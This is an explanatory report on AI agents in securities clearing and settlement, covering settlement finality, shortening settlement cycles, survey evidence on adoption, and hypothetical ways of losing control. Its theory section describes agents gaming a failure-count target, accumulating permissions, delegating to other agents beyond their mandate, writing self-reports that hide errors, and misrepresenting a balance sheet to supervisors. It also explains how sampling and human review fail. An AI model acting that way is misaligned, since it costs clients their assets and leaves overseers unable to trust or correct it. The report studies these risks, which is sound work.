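# AI agents in trading, clearing and settlement: how control could be lost and what keeps it

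## How a trade is cleared and settled, and who can stop it

Clearing and settlement complete a trade in shares, bonds or other securities after a buyer and a seller have agreed on it. Clearing covers everything between agreement and settlement: confirming the details, adding up who owes what to whom, and guaranteeing that both sides will meet their obligations. Settlement is the transfer of the securities to the buyer and the money to the seller. A small number of specialised organisations, called financial market infrastructures, do most of this work. In the UK, one securities depository settles over £1 trillion of transactions a day, according to the Bank of England (2026), which supervises it.

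Banks, brokers and market infrastructures are beginning to give some of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using tools, with limited human direction. An agent could take a financial action that nobody notices, stops or corrects in time. How serious this risk is depends partly on the agent and partly on the systems and rules around it. At some stages of a trade, one person can cancel it with a keystroke. At others, the counterparty must consent, and after a legally defined point nobody can cancel it.

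### From the order to the trade

Suppose a fund manager in the United States wants to buy 1,000 shares of a company trading at $50, but the order goes out for 10,000.

The order first goes to a broker, whose software checks it against limits on size, price and credit and then sends it to an exchange. The manager or the broker can cancel it without asking anyone until the exchange finds a seller. Finding one may take hours if the manager has set a low price, but it takes a small fraction of a second if the manager will pay the market price. In practice, only the broker's limits can stop an order at the market price, and an order for 10,000 shares of a large company will often pass them.

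The exchange's matching engine then pairs the order with offers to sell, which creates a contract the buyer can no longer withdraw from. US exchanges can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, and a member generally has 30 minutes to request this. But whether a trade qualifies depends on how far its price was from the market price, so an order for ten times too many shares would not qualify if it was filled at an ordinary price.

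### The clearing house in the middle

Next the exchange sends the details to the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), the central counterparty for US exchange trades and a subsidiary of the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC). NSCC's capture system validates the details, reports them back to the firms and passes them to risk management and settlement, according to DTCC executive Bill Kapogiannis in Markets Media's *DTCC streamlines trade capture*. Validation will not catch the manager's mistake, because the exchange supplied both halves of the trade and both show 10,000. Once NSCC validates the trade, it guarantees completion even if one side defaults, according to DTCC.

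A central counterparty can give that guarantee because it becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer. The contract between the two brokers is replaced by two new ones, one between each broker and the clearing house, so neither broker has to worry about whether the other is sound. However, anyone who wants to undo a mistake no longer has a counterparty to contact. On an anonymous exchange the buyer never knew who the seller was, and both now have obligations to the clearing house instead. Only clearing members deal with it directly, so if the manager cannot pay for the extra shares, the member that cleared the trade must.

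If a member fails before settlement, the clearing house still has to take or deliver the shares, at whatever price the market has reached by then. It therefore collects margin, which is collateral against losses if a member defaults. The manager's trade is worth $500,000 instead of $50,000, so at an illustrative margin rate of 10 per cent, the margin call would be $50,000 instead of $5,000. Somebody at the broker may well notice the difference. But margin is only a limited check on mistaken trades, because a member satisfies the clearing house by paying the call, whether or not anyone intended the trade.

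If a failed member's margin doesn't cover its losses, the clearing house can draw on a default fund to which all clearing members contribute. It typically uses the failed member's own margin and contribution first, then some of its own capital, and then the other members' contributions. (NSCC combines margin and default fund in a single Clearing Fund; UK clearing houses keep the two apart.) Under the usual standard, "cover-2", a clearing house holds enough money in advance to survive the failure of the two member groups whose default would use up the most shared resources. In its 2025 stress test, the Bank of England found that every UK clearing house met this standard in the main scenario. It then ran about 1,000 harsher scenarios, the most severe of 50,000 it had generated, and ten of them exhausted the prefunded resources. All ten involved shocks well beyond the historical worst.

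The test is reassuring about whether clearing houses would have enough money if large members failed in a terrible market. It provides little evidence about mistaken instructions, where a solvent member pays for the wrong trades. Clearing also depends on people more than the word "infrastructure" suggests. When UK clearing houses and thirty-five others rehearsed the default of a major member in November 2025, participants named the staff's experience as one of the strengths of the exercise.

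Meanwhile the manager has to tell the broker which client accounts will receive the shares. This allocation must match the records of the broker and of the custodian, the bank that holds the clients' securities. Market Business News' *EU move to next-day securities settlement puts pressure on post-trade operations* describes how a mismatch in account, quantity or settlement location can take time to resolve. The mistake will probably come to light at this stage, because the three funds expected 1,000 shares between them and the records show 10,000. The manager can change the allocation fairly easily, but the purchase stands, so the manager has to sell the extra 9,000 shares at the going price. If that has fallen to $48, the correction costs $18,000.

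### Netting, and one wrong entry

NSCC's Continuous Net Settlement system nets each member's purchases and sales of a security into a single amount to receive or deliver per settlement day, instead of settling each trade separately, according to DTCC's *Equity, Corporate & Muni Debt Transaction Processing*. On an average day in 2020, netting reduced $1.77 trillion of trades to just under $38 billion of final settlement, a cut of 98 per cent by DTCC's figures.

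Suppose firm A owes B 100, B owes C 90 and C owes A 80. Paying each debt separately would move 270. With netting, each firm pays or receives only the difference between what it owes and what it is owed. A owes 100 and is owed 80, so it pays 20 to the clearing house. B is owed 100 and owes 90, while C is owed 90 and owes 80, so the clearing house uses A's 20 to pay them 10 each.

Now suppose A's debt to B goes into the system as 10 instead of 100.

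| Firm | Correct entries | One wrong entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | pays 20 | receives 70 |
| B | receives 10 | pays 80 |
| C | receives 10 | receives 10 |

A and B have each moved by 90, in opposite directions. C's figure has not changed, so C has no reason to query it, although its 10 now comes from B rather than A. B had expected to receive money that day. If it cannot find 80 by the deadline, the clearing house must itself pay the 70 due to A and the 10 due to C, and it may begin default procedures against B, even though someone else left out the zero.

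Before settlement, someone can easily fix the error by correcting the entry and having the system run the sum again. After settlement, A has to send 90 to B, and B depends on A being willing and able to do so.

Comparing A's record of the debt with B's would catch this error, provided the two firms keep independent records. It would not catch the problem with the fund manager's order, because all the records agree and the problem is what the manager wanted. An agent can make either kind of mistake, and the second is harder for clearing software to detect.

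### Settlement and the point of no return

On the settlement date, NSCC instructs the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the US securities depository, to move shares from the accounts of members that owe them to NSCC's account, and then to the members due to receive them. DTC processes these transfers almost instantly as electronic entries. The shares move free of payment, and each member's money settles separately through NSCC as a net amount.

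Many other settlements use delivery against payment, in which the system transfers the securities only if the money moves too. This protects a seller from handing over shares without being paid, but it does not stop an unintended trade. If a buyer purchases 10,000 shares by mistake, the transfer still goes through as long as the buyer has the money and the seller has the shares.

For large payments, central banks run real-time gross settlement systems, such as CHAPS in the UK, which complete each payment individually, in full and immediately. Unlike with netting, firms don't wait for the end of a batch, and if one firm fails to pay, the amounts the others owe don't have to be recalculated. But firms need much more cash on hand, and there is no time to correct a figure and rerun the calculation before settlement.

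A settlement fails when it does not happen on the intended day. The seller may lack the shares, the buyer may lack the cash, or their instructions may disagree. The failure is often only a delay, since the instruction usually stays in the system, which tries again. EU law provides for cash penalties on the participant at fault, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2075* (2025), and Douglas (2026), in *The cost of failed settlement in a T+1 world*, adds operational costs and damage to reputation. So a firm that pauses an agent's instructions while it investigates may have to pay these penalties and costs if the pause delays settlement.

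European depositories offer a function called "hold and release", which lets a firm send an instruction early, have it matched with the counterparty's, and keep it from settling until the firm releases it. EU rules will require wider use of this function from October 2027, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU sets October 2027 deadline for single-day trade settlement shift* (2026). The function is meant to make settlement more efficient, but a firm could also use it to require human approval, provided the agent that writes the instruction cannot release it.

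Once a transfer has gone through, the law no longer allows anyone to revoke or unwind it, a rule known as settlement finality. The rule covers mistaken transfers too, but having no finality would be worse, because the liquidator of a bankrupt bank could reverse the previous day's transfers, along with those of every firm that had since relied on them. The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 leaves each system to define the moment after which neither a participant nor a third party can revoke an order. That moment can come before the assets move. In many European depositories, a firm can withdraw its own instruction only until the system has matched it with the other side's. After that, both firms must agree to the withdrawal.

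After finality, a mistake can therefore be corrected only by a new transfer in the opposite direction. If the recipient consents, this may take minutes. If the recipient refuses, the sender has to go to court and argue that the recipient has no right to keep what arrived by mistake. A court that agrees will normally order the recipient to make a new payment or delivery, leaving the original entry in place. By then, the judgment may be worth little if the recipient is insolvent or has sold the shares. Our fund manager has nobody to sue, because the sellers delivered what the manager's order asked for.

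### How much time is left

The settlement cycle is the time between a trade and its settlement. T+0 means settlement on the day of the trade, T+1 means one business day later, and T+2 means two. The United States moved to T+1 in May 2024. An EU regulation applies T+1 to most securities trades on trading venues from 11 October 2027, and the UK has chosen the same date. The UK government published a draft instrument with its policy note *Mandating T+1 settlement in the UK* (2025). In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *UK Plans Oct. 11, 2027, T+1 Start as Securities Lenders Address Gaps* (2026) still described the move as planned.

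Under T+2, a trade made in Paris at 15:00 on a Monday settles on Wednesday, so if the back office finds a mistake on Tuesday morning, it has the rest of that day to fix it. Under T+1, the trade settles on Tuesday, and the back office finds the same mistake on settlement day. The EU has also brought forward the deadlines for the steps before settlement. Legal 500's *Getting Set For T+1* (2026) reports that from 7 December 2026 professional clients must send written allocations and confirmations by 23:00 Central European Time on the trade date, and that from October 2027 depositories must require settlement instructions by 23:59 that night where feasible. The Paris desk therefore has eight hours, mostly in the evening, to send its allocations.

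Same-day settlement leaves even less time to stop a trade. NSCC accepts same-day trades until 11:30 Eastern Time, nets them in hourly batches and passes the results to DTC for near-instant settlement. If a trade arrives just before the last batch, there could be well under an hour to reconsider it. Few trades settle this way now, and the EU and the UK allow it but do not require it.

Shorter cycles also reduce risk, because on every day between trade and settlement the other side can go bankrupt or the price can move against a firm that is waiting. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, concluded in 2024 that T+1 would significantly reduce those risks and free capital that firms now set aside for margin. But T+1 also gives a firm less time to correct its own mistakes, so the net effect on a firm depends on how well it catches errors on the day of the trade.

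Longer operating hours remove the part of the night when nothing can move and a mistake has to wait for the morning shift, though they need not shorten the time between trade and settlement.

US exchanges have been open from 04:00 to 20:00 Eastern Time, closing for eight hours overnight. Graham (2026), in *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday*, reported that five of them planned to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, on Sunday 6 December 2026, which would shorten the closure to one hour. Until then, overnight trading had run only on alternative trading systems. SEC staff put it at about 0.9 per cent of share volume, though it had grown 359 per cent in a year, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026). NSCC has cleared trades from Sunday 20:00 to Friday 20:00 since June 2026, according to Asset Servicing Times' *DTCC’s NSCC extends clearing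 hours to 24/5 model*.

Payment systems are also moving to longer hours. CHAPS runs from 06:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, and the Bank of England plans to open it at 01:30 from September 2027, making a 16.5-hour day (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE consultation extending RTGS and CHAPS settlement hours*, 2026). The Bank's consultation, as reproduced by EIN Presswire, also proposes an extra settlement day, most likely Sunday, no earlier than 2029. It proposes extending the hours to 22 a day from Sunday to Friday no earlier than 2031, which would cut the nightly gap from twelve hours to two.

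Shorter deadlines also push firms to automate. According to the UK's policy note, faster settlement may encourage firms to replace manual processes, and ESMA calls automation essential to the move. Neither refers specifically to AI agents, but a back office with half the time to handle the same number of exceptions has a clear reason to buy software that promises to resolve them overnight.

### Algorithms, scripts and agents

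Finance has used automation for decades. A trading algorithm places orders using rules or a fitted model that someone fixed in advance. A typical one splits a large order into smaller ones and places them through the day. It may trade too fast for a human to follow, and its results may surprise its owners, but the kinds of action it can take are decided before it starts.

In conventional back-office automation, a script compares the manager's allocation with the broker's record. If they agree, it sends the settlement instruction. If they differ, it puts the trade in a queue for a person.

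A firm could give that queue to an AI agent with the goal of clearing it by midnight. For one mismatch, the agent might read the broker's email, look up the client's standing settlement details, decide that the broker has the right quantity, and submit an amended instruction. It might handle the next mismatch differently. Nobody specifies these steps in advance, which makes the agent useful for exceptions, the cases the script could not handle. It also makes the agent harder to test than the script. A tester can try every branch of the script, but cannot list everything an agent might do with an email account and access to the settlement system.

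The line between agents and older automation is not always sharp. A fixed process that uses a language model only to read a number from a scanned confirmation is still ordinary automation, even though the model can misread the number. An agent may also decide to trade and then start a trading algorithm that generates the orders. Even without an agent, a faulty algorithm can lose a great deal of money before anyone turns it off. Judging how far firms have moved from scripts to agents requires survey evidence.

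### What counts as loss of control

Here, loss of control means that the people responsible for an agent cannot notice, stop or correct its actions in time to prevent serious harm. The agent need not have goals, deceive anyone or be especially clever. A simple agent with a wide mandate could be enough if its trades settle quickly.

People can stop an action if *n* + *d* is less than *w*, where *n* is the time until somebody notices the action, *d* is the time they need to decide and intervene, and *w* is the time until the action becomes final. Suppose an agent submits a wrong CHAPS payment at 02:00, the first person to arrive notices it at 05:00, and cancelling it takes half an hour. Today the payment cannot settle before 06:00, so *w* is four hours, *n* + *d* is three and a half hours, and staff can cancel the payment in time. Once CHAPS opens at 01:30, the same payment could settle within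 moments of being submitted, before anyone arrives, even if the agent and the staff perform as before.

Finality makes loss of control more likely but does not guarantee it. The firm can still ask for the money back, and if the recipient is a solvent bank that returns it promptly, people have corrected the action in time and the harm is slight. Deciding whether harm is "serious" also takes judgement. A loss that barely affects a large dealer could put a small broker out of business, and harm that reaches clients or other clearing members should count for more than harm a firm can absorb itself.

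Some losses on the fund manager's trade would not meet the definition of loss of control. If a person or an agent types 10,000 instead of 1,000, and the desk spots it in the afternoon and sells the excess at a loss of $18,000, that is an ordinary error. If the manager meant to buy 10,000 and the price fell by $2, the $20,000 is a market loss. If an employee deliberately sent the shares to his own account, that is fraud rather than loss of control, even if he used an agent, because the agent did what he wanted. Fraud and loss of control can overlap, for instance when an outsider tricks a firm's agent into sending payments that the firm cannot stop.

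The same trade could go worse. An agent whose goal is to empty the queue by midnight finds 9,000 shares that no client account expects. It allocates them to whichever accounts have room, borrows cash to pay for them, and sends matching instructions to the custodian, all within its permissions. The records now all agree, so the checks that compare them raise no alert. If the staff discover this the next morning and can still reverse it, the damage is limited. If the transfers are final, the clients' cash has gone and the broker cannot meet its next margin call, the staff have lost control of the agent, even if it has already finished its work and stopped.

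## Surveys and disclosures: what agents are used for now

The broker in that last example had let its agent change allocations, borrow cash and send instructions without asking anyone. Surveys suggest that about half of financial firms are at least trying out AI agents, but they don't show how many firms give an agent that much authority. In the cases that firms and official bodies describe in detail, a person usually makes the final decision. None of the cases below involves an agent that sends binding clearing or settlement instructions.

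A bank can give an agent more or less authority. When a trade's settlement details don't match the counterparty's, an agent with the least authority reads the emails and drafts a summary for the person handling the trade. With a little more, it proposes a fix, such as changing an account number, and the person makes it. At the next level, the agent prepares the amended instruction and the system sends it once a person approves. With the most authority, the agent sends the instruction without approval. A mistake in a summary has no effect until someone relies on it, but a wrong instruction sent this way may settle before anyone has seen it.

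### How many firms use agents

According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52 per cent of the financial firms surveyed are actively adopting "agentic AI". The Centre uses this term for systems that take a goal, break it into tasks, use tools such as databases, and change their approach as results come in. Its definition is close to this report's definition of an AI agent.

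The 52 per cent combines the 29 per cent of firms that are piloting agents with the 23 per cent that have reached the stages the Centre calls "scaling" or "transforming". Cambridge Judge Business School's press announcement, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the whole 52 per cent as "experimenting", while a later chapter of the report uses the same number for the "rapid deployment" of agents. "Experimenting" is the better word for the firms running pilots, which make up more than half of the group. The 23 per cent is the right figure for agents in regular work, and it is close to the 21 per cent that the Centre quotes from a survey by NVIDIA, a chipmaker with an interest in the technology's success.

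The Centre surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, reaching them through partner organisations, direct approaches and LinkedIn. Of these, 203 were fintechs (young, technology-led firms) and 149 were traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. Among the fintechs, 57 per cent had adopted agents, compared with 45 per cent of the traditional institutions, but the shares with agents past the pilot stage were almost equal (25 and 23 per cent). Over a third of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, and only 49 had more than 5,000. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the big banks and brokers whose mistakes would matter most to a clearing house.

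Firms also chose whether to respond, and the Centre warns that those more engaged with AI may have been more likely to do so. If firms with agents were twice as likely to answer as firms without them, a true adoption rate of 35 per cent would appear as 52 per cent in the survey. Nobody knows the real ratio. But the answers are at least nine months old, and adoption has probably risen since.

A more basic problem is that the survey doesn't measure what agents are authorised to do. "Transforming" describes how far a technology has changed an organisation, and a firm could qualify with thousands of agents that only summarise documents. Another firm might be piloting a single agent that can send payments. The survey would count the first firm as more advanced, although a mistake by an agent could do more harm to the second.

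The spending figures suggest that many of the agents are modest. Of the 149 fintechs that disclosed their annual spending on AI, 45 per cent spent less than $10,000. That is enough for subscriptions to packaged tools, but probably not for building an agent into a firm's settlement systems and testing it properly.

The Centre's list of 28 uses of AI doesn't show what agents do either, because its figures cover AI of every kind, including statistical models that firms have used for years. Process automation is the most common use, with 47 per cent of firms piloting or developing it and 32 per cent fully deploying it. This could include the back-office work of matching and correcting trades, but it could equally mean sorting invoices. Another 106 firms reported using AI for trading and portfolio intelligence.

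### What vendors say their products can do

The Centre's figures on authority come from companies that sell AI to financial firms. It asked them for the most autonomous mode their products allow, and 143 answered.

| Most autonomous mode offered | Share of vendors |
|---|---|
| AI recommends, a person decides | 21% |
| AI acts after a person approves | 29% |
| AI acts, a person can intervene | 26% |
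| AI acts with no person involved | 24% |

Half of these vendors sell something that can act without prior approval. The share is 60 per cent among those specialising in financial services, which the Centre thinks may be because specialist products have regulatory rules and risk thresholds built in. Its examples of suitable work are monitoring transactions and sorting alerts. Neither task requires the power to move money or securities, though a wrong decision in either can do harm.

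These percentages are shares of vendors, not installations, and are based on the highest level of autonomy each product offers, which customers may not use. A bank can buy a product that can act alone and still require approval for everything it does. Vendors also have a commercial reason to describe their products as autonomous, and nobody checked their answers. The figures therefore don't show that a quarter of the AI in finance runs without people.

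Firms seem uneasy about how much control they are giving up. In the same survey, 55 per cent of them named loss of human oversight as a leading risk of AI, compared with 42 per cent of regulators. Regulators are not well placed to judge the risk, since only 24 per cent of the authorities that responded collect data on how widely firms use AI.

### What the documented agents may do

Case descriptions are more useful here than percentages because they sometimes show who makes the final decision. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, includes several in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation report published in June 2026. The report also proposes practices for firms to follow.

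The most detailed case is a large international bank's agent that watches for new patterns of fraud and writes rules to catch them. The agent runs continuously, but the bank's fraud team must approve every new rule before it takes effect. According to the FSB, the agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20 per cent in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The FSB says the agent "helped" with that fall but does not estimate what would have happened without it.

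This agent needs approval for each rule it writes, but not for each payment the rule affects. The bank processes millions of payments a day, so a rule that a reviewer approves in a few minutes may affect thousands of them. If the rule is too broad, it will stop legitimate payments until somebody notices. A person is still in control if the team has time to test each rule properly, but that becomes harder as the agent writes more rules.

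In most of the other cases, the agents have less authority. Some large banks and brokers have given traders research agents that use several sources of market data to compare ways of hedging a position. The trader then decides what to do. A medium-sized bank uses generative AI to prepare loan proposals for small businesses. The system cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes and extracted financial data with "over 80%" accuracy.

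That accuracy may be good enough for a draft that a credit officer will check, but it would be far too low for settlement. If software had an 80 per cent chance of getting each field right, and the errors were independent, it would get three fields in an instruction all right only 51 per cent of the time. Reading loan documents is a different task, and an agent might do much better with standardised settlement data, but success at drafting is poor evidence that an agent is ready to act alone.

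### Trading

The FSB found "little evidence at present" of generative AI being used for fully autonomous trading. Firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare instructions to buy or sell. If an agent only prepares the instruction, a person or another system still has to release the order.

The FSB cites the Financial Markets Standards Board's (FMSB) *AI in Trading* (2026) for its finding, so the two reports should count as one piece of evidence. The FMSB, a private body of market participants, based its review on discussions with its members. It concluded that firms were not understood to be using generative AI in direct trading, and that human traders could oversee and intervene in the systems that did use AI. The members know what their trading desks do, but they also have an interest in reassuring regulators, and the FMSB argues in the same review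 that there is no clear need for separate rules on AI.

The FMSB describes three main uses of AI in trading:

- Support tools do jobs such as reading a client's chat message and creating a trade ticket from it.
- Input modules, which the FMSB says practitioners mention most often, forecast prices or trading volumes for a conventional algorithm to use.
- AI can also form part of the trading system's own logic, for example in a smart order router, which chooses the exchange to which each order goes.

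A smart order router chooses exchanges without anyone approving each choice, but it is not an AI agent in the sense used here because it makes only one kind of choice. The FMSB's list of sample uses also includes "trading bots" that can act on a person's behalf or carry out longer sequences of tasks. These would be much closer to AI agents, but the list mixes established uses with experimental ones and doesn't show whether anyone has used such a bot.

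What the FMSB means by supervision also matters, because a system that is "not fully autonomous" can still do a good deal on its own. A trader who watches a system and can switch it off is supervising it, even if it places thousands of orders without the trader's approval. At that speed, the trader can stop the next order but probably not the current one.

Euromoney's *Foreign exchange* refers to "fully autonomous trading algos" at the Dutch bank ING. These may well be trading algorithms rather than agents, and the FMSB might call them supervised if a trader can turn them off. Without knowing what they can decide on their own, we can't conclude that they contradict the FSB.

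Firms may be under-reporting their use of AI. GlobalCapital's *AI adoption soars as capital markets push to automate* quotes Johannes Kramer, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, whose impression was that firms "oftentimes downplayed" their use of AI in front-office trading, possibly for regulatory or reputational reasons. Several investment banks declined to discuss the subject with GlobalCapital. Under-reporting would make AI use look lower than it is, whereas the Cambridge survey may overstate use because enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Kramer's impression is thin evidence, but it is a good reason not to assume that firms make little use of AI just because there is little evidence of it.

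Supervisors seem to think widespread use of agents is still to come. *AI in capital markets*, by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, discusses what authorities should do "before AI trading agents are deployed at scale".

Retail customers may be moving faster than the banks. Robinhood, a US broker that serves individual investors, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. The FMSB's review covers only wholesale markets, where institutions deal with one another, so its conclusion doesn't apply to these accounts. The number of accounts is another measure of adoption, and it doesn't show how many of the agents trade regularly, how much money they control, or how many customers approve each order.

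### Clearing and settlement

There is much less evidence on clearing and settlement. The FSB reports that financial market infrastructures are exploring AI that detects unusual transactions and inconsistent data, and "AI-driven settlement, reconciliation, and compliance systems". Some are exploring or already introducing models that improve stress tests or give early warning of a default. Some large exchanges use AI to look for market abuse.

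Most of these systems read data and alert somebody. The phrase "AI-driven settlement" is too vague to show whether a system does more than that. It could describe a model that only predicts which trades will fail to settle, or an agent that rewrites the instructions for those trades and submits them. The FSB's overview gives no example of such an agent, and the Cambridge Centre's 28 uses do not include clearing or settlement. Neither source describes an infrastructure, or a bank or broker that uses one, letting an agent issue binding clearing or settlement instructions.

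Such an agent could still exist, because a custodian or broker could give one this authority without announcing it. Regulators do not seem especially worried so far. Of the 69 authorities that told the Cambridge Centre how the industry's use of AI affects their objectives for market infrastructure, 35 per cent called it supportive and only 6 per cent called it challenging.

An agent with no authority in clearing can still create obligations there. A clearing member is liable for its customers' trades, so a broker that lets an agent place orders on its own also lets it commit that member, up to whatever limits the broker's software enforces.

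## Theory: how agents could put clearing and settlement beyond human correction

None of the agents in those surveys and case reports sends binding clearing or settlement instructions, so how one might escape correction is still theoretical. In the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) start from a mismatch between agents and the systems they would instruct. A language model may answer the same question differently on different days, while a settlement system treats every valid instruction alike and makes it final. They think the danger comes from letting the model drive the settlement system without proper controls.

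A custodian bank might give an agent its queue of unmatched settlement instructions to repair before the deadline. The agent could read emails, amend or cancel an instruction, and send a new one.

### A target met the wrong way

The bank wants fewer failed settlements, because failures cost it penalties. It therefore scores the agent on how many instructions fail each day.

Suppose a client has sold 1,000 shares, but the buyer's broker has sent an instruction for 10,000. The agent could find out which number is right, but the broker's staff may have gone home. It could instead cancel the client's instruction, since a cancelled instruction cannot fail. Or it could copy the broker's quantity and price, so that the two sides match and the trade settles. Either of these lowers the day's count of failed instructions. If the agent cancels, the client still owes the shares and nobody is working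 on delivering them. If it copies the broker's figures, the buyer receives 9,000 shares that the client meant to keep. The transfer is final by the time the client reads its statement, and the buyer may not want to sell the shares back.

The Financial Stability Board calls this reward hacking, meaning that an AI system finds a shortcut that raises its score without achieving the intended goal. In its final guidance of October 2026, the board warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. At an October 2025 workshop co-hosted by OSFI, Canada's banking supervisor, a speaker similarly warned that AI systems may exploit loopholes in how their objectives are defined and so get round controls and limits, according to OSFI's *FIFAI II*.

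These are warnings, and none includes a count of incidents. A clerk with the same target might also be tempted to cancel difficult instructions, but would know why the bank counts failures and would expect questions after cancelling fifty in an afternoon. The bank could count cancellations as failures too, but removing that shortcut would make the other one more attractive.

### Permissions that add up

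At first the repair agent can only correct account numbers. It does this well, so after three months its managers let it change quantities, then email counterparties, and then release instructions that the bank has put on hold. Each permission saves somebody work and seems small compared with the earlier ones. But the agent can now both change the receiving account and release the instruction, so it may be able to send a client's securities to the wrong firm, even though nobody decided to allow that.

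Delegation extends an agent's reach further. Suppose a client is 5,000 shares short because of a typing error. The repair agent asks the bank's securities lending agent to borrow the shares. The lending agent needs cash as collateral, so it asks the treasury agent, which sells a government bond to raise it. All three agents have acted within their permissions, but the bank has sold a bond because of a typing error. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) calls this layered delegation. A firm that checks only the first agent's authority will miss the problem, because every economically significant step has to stay within the firm's mandate.

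In its final guidance, the Financial Stability Board recognises that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). By June, a risk committee that approved the repair agent in January may be relying on an assessment of what is effectively a different system.

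Correction then becomes slow. Taking away the repair agent's access doesn't undo the share loan or the bond sale. Somebody has to find both before anyone can reverse them, and OSFI warns that replicating the path by which agents reached a decision is "virtually impossible". A bank that logs every request between its agents could at least list the transactions, even if it couldn't explain them.

### Faster than review

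Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) write in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, that faster trading, clearing and settlement make a process harder to stop when it goes wrong. A simple formula gives a first estimate of how much could go wrong before it is stopped.

Suppose the agent repairs *r* = 40 instructions a minute, with an average value of *v* = $2 million. After a software update, a share *e* = 5 per cent of its repairs are wrong, and the staff take *d* = 15 minutes to notice the fault and stop the agent. (Here *d* covers the whole delay, which the earlier inequality split into *n* and *d*.) The expected value of the wrong repairs is

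*r* × *v* × *e* × *d* = 40 × $2 million × 0.05 × 15 = $60 million.

That is 30 wrong instructions out of 600. If they become final within the 15 minutes, the staff can only ask for the assets back.

The bank could require a person to check every repair before it goes out. At three minutes a check, this would keep 120 people busy at any one time, which would defeat the purpose of having the agent. The Financial Stability Board considers it impractical for people to monitor agents' decisions in real time as firms use more agents. Davidovic and Tourpe note that holding a payment for human approval can leave other firms short of cash, and that human review is not enough by itself when failures come quickly or in clusters.

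A cheaper option is to check a sample after the instructions go out. Six people could check one repair in 20. On average, the agent would then make 20 wrong repairs, worth $40 million, for each one that reaches a reviewer, and it would make a few more during the three minutes of checking. The $40 million doesn't depend on the agent's accuracy. If only 0.5 per cent of repairs were wrong, it would still take about 20 wrong repairs for one to turn up in the sample. But the agent would take 100 minutes to make them instead of 10, so more of them would have settled by then.

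The $60 million is also an average, which can mislead when errors are correlated. If each repair has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the total will nearly always fall between $30 million and $90 million. If instead there is a 5 per cent chance that the update has corrupted every repair, the average is still $60 million, but the total will be either zero or $1.2 billion.

The formula does not measure loss either. Matching against the other side's records will block some of the wrong instructions, and many recipients will return what they should not have received. If matching stopped half of the $60 million and the bank recovered 90 per cent of the rest, it would lose $3 million. But the formula also omits later costs, such as those of a client that never receives its shares and so cannot deliver them to somebody else.

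### Approval by habit

Suppose the bank keeps human approval for its largest repairs. At three minutes each, a reviewer can check 160 in an eight-hour shift. If 5 per cent are wrong, the reviewer finds about eight errors a shift, which is enough to stay alert, but if 0.5 per cent are wrong, there is less than one. Rejecting a good repair delays a settlement and brings a complaint the same afternoon, while approving a bad one may have no visible consequence for days. After a few months, the reviewer may be approving repairs at a glance. A wrong instruction then goes out marked as approved by a person, so the staff who handle it next have less reason to check it.

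Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output uncritically. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed advice they knew came from an AI, even when it conflicted with the information they had and with their own interests. Other research in their review suggests that people start out more sceptical of algorithms than of other people but, once they trust an algorithm, tend to trust it blindly. People also abandon an algorithm faster than they would a person when they learn of its errors.

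This is reasonable evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show how large the bias would be among settlement staff, who are experienced and could lose their jobs over a bad approval. Even a moderate effect would matter. In the sampling example, if reviewers missed half of the errors they were shown, the expected value of wrong repairs would rise from $40 million to $80 million. According to the Financial Stability Board, one misconception that can undermine oversight is the belief that human involvement ensures it is effective.

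### An agent that reports on itself

The bank's managers read a daily report of how many instructions failed and how many the agent repaired, rather than watching the queue themselves. The easiest way to produce the report is to have the agent write it.

Suppose the agent misreads an email and sends a client's shares to the wrong account. Based on that misreading, it marks the case as resolved, and the case appears in the report as a success. After three months of good reports, the managers cut the share of repairs sent for review from one in 20 to one in 50. The expected value of wrong repairs made before one reaches a reviewer rises from $40 million to $100 million. Without any deception by the agent, the same misreading caused the error, hid it, and contributed to the managers' decision to check less.

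A worse version of the same thing could involve deceiving supervisors. Cecchetti and colleagues imagine a model tasked with keeping a firm compliant with prudential requirements, the rules on how much capital and cash it must hold. The model might send supervisors reports that misrepresent the firm's balance sheet. The example is hypothetical but plausible, because changing a report is often easier than changing a balance sheet, and an agent scored on the report would get the same reward either way.

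The bank could use a second agent to check the first, and the Financial Stability Board thinks effective monitoring may sometimes require this. OSFI reports that participants in the Canadian workshop suggested running the two agents on different models. Two agents built on the same model may well misread the same email in the same way, and the second would confirm the first one's mistake. Even different models may agree on a wrong reading if both work only from the email. The better check is a source that the agent did not write, such as the depository's own statement of what the client holds.

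### An agent nobody can afford to switch off

A clearing member has to deliver collateral whenever the clearing house calls for margin. Suppose the member uses an agent to forecast the calls, choose the collateral and send the transfers. Over two years, the team that used to do this shrinks from thirty people to four.

One morning at 09:00, the four discover that the agent has been pledging clients' securities against the firm's own trades. A large margin call is due at 10:00. If they switch the agent off, they will have an hour to do its work by hand, which none of them has done for two years. If they miss the deadline, the clearing house may declare the firm in default. So they leave the agent running, and it pledges more of the clients' securities. The kill switch works, but using it could cause more harm than the fault itself. This is still loss of control, because they cannot stop the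 agent in time to prevent serious harm.

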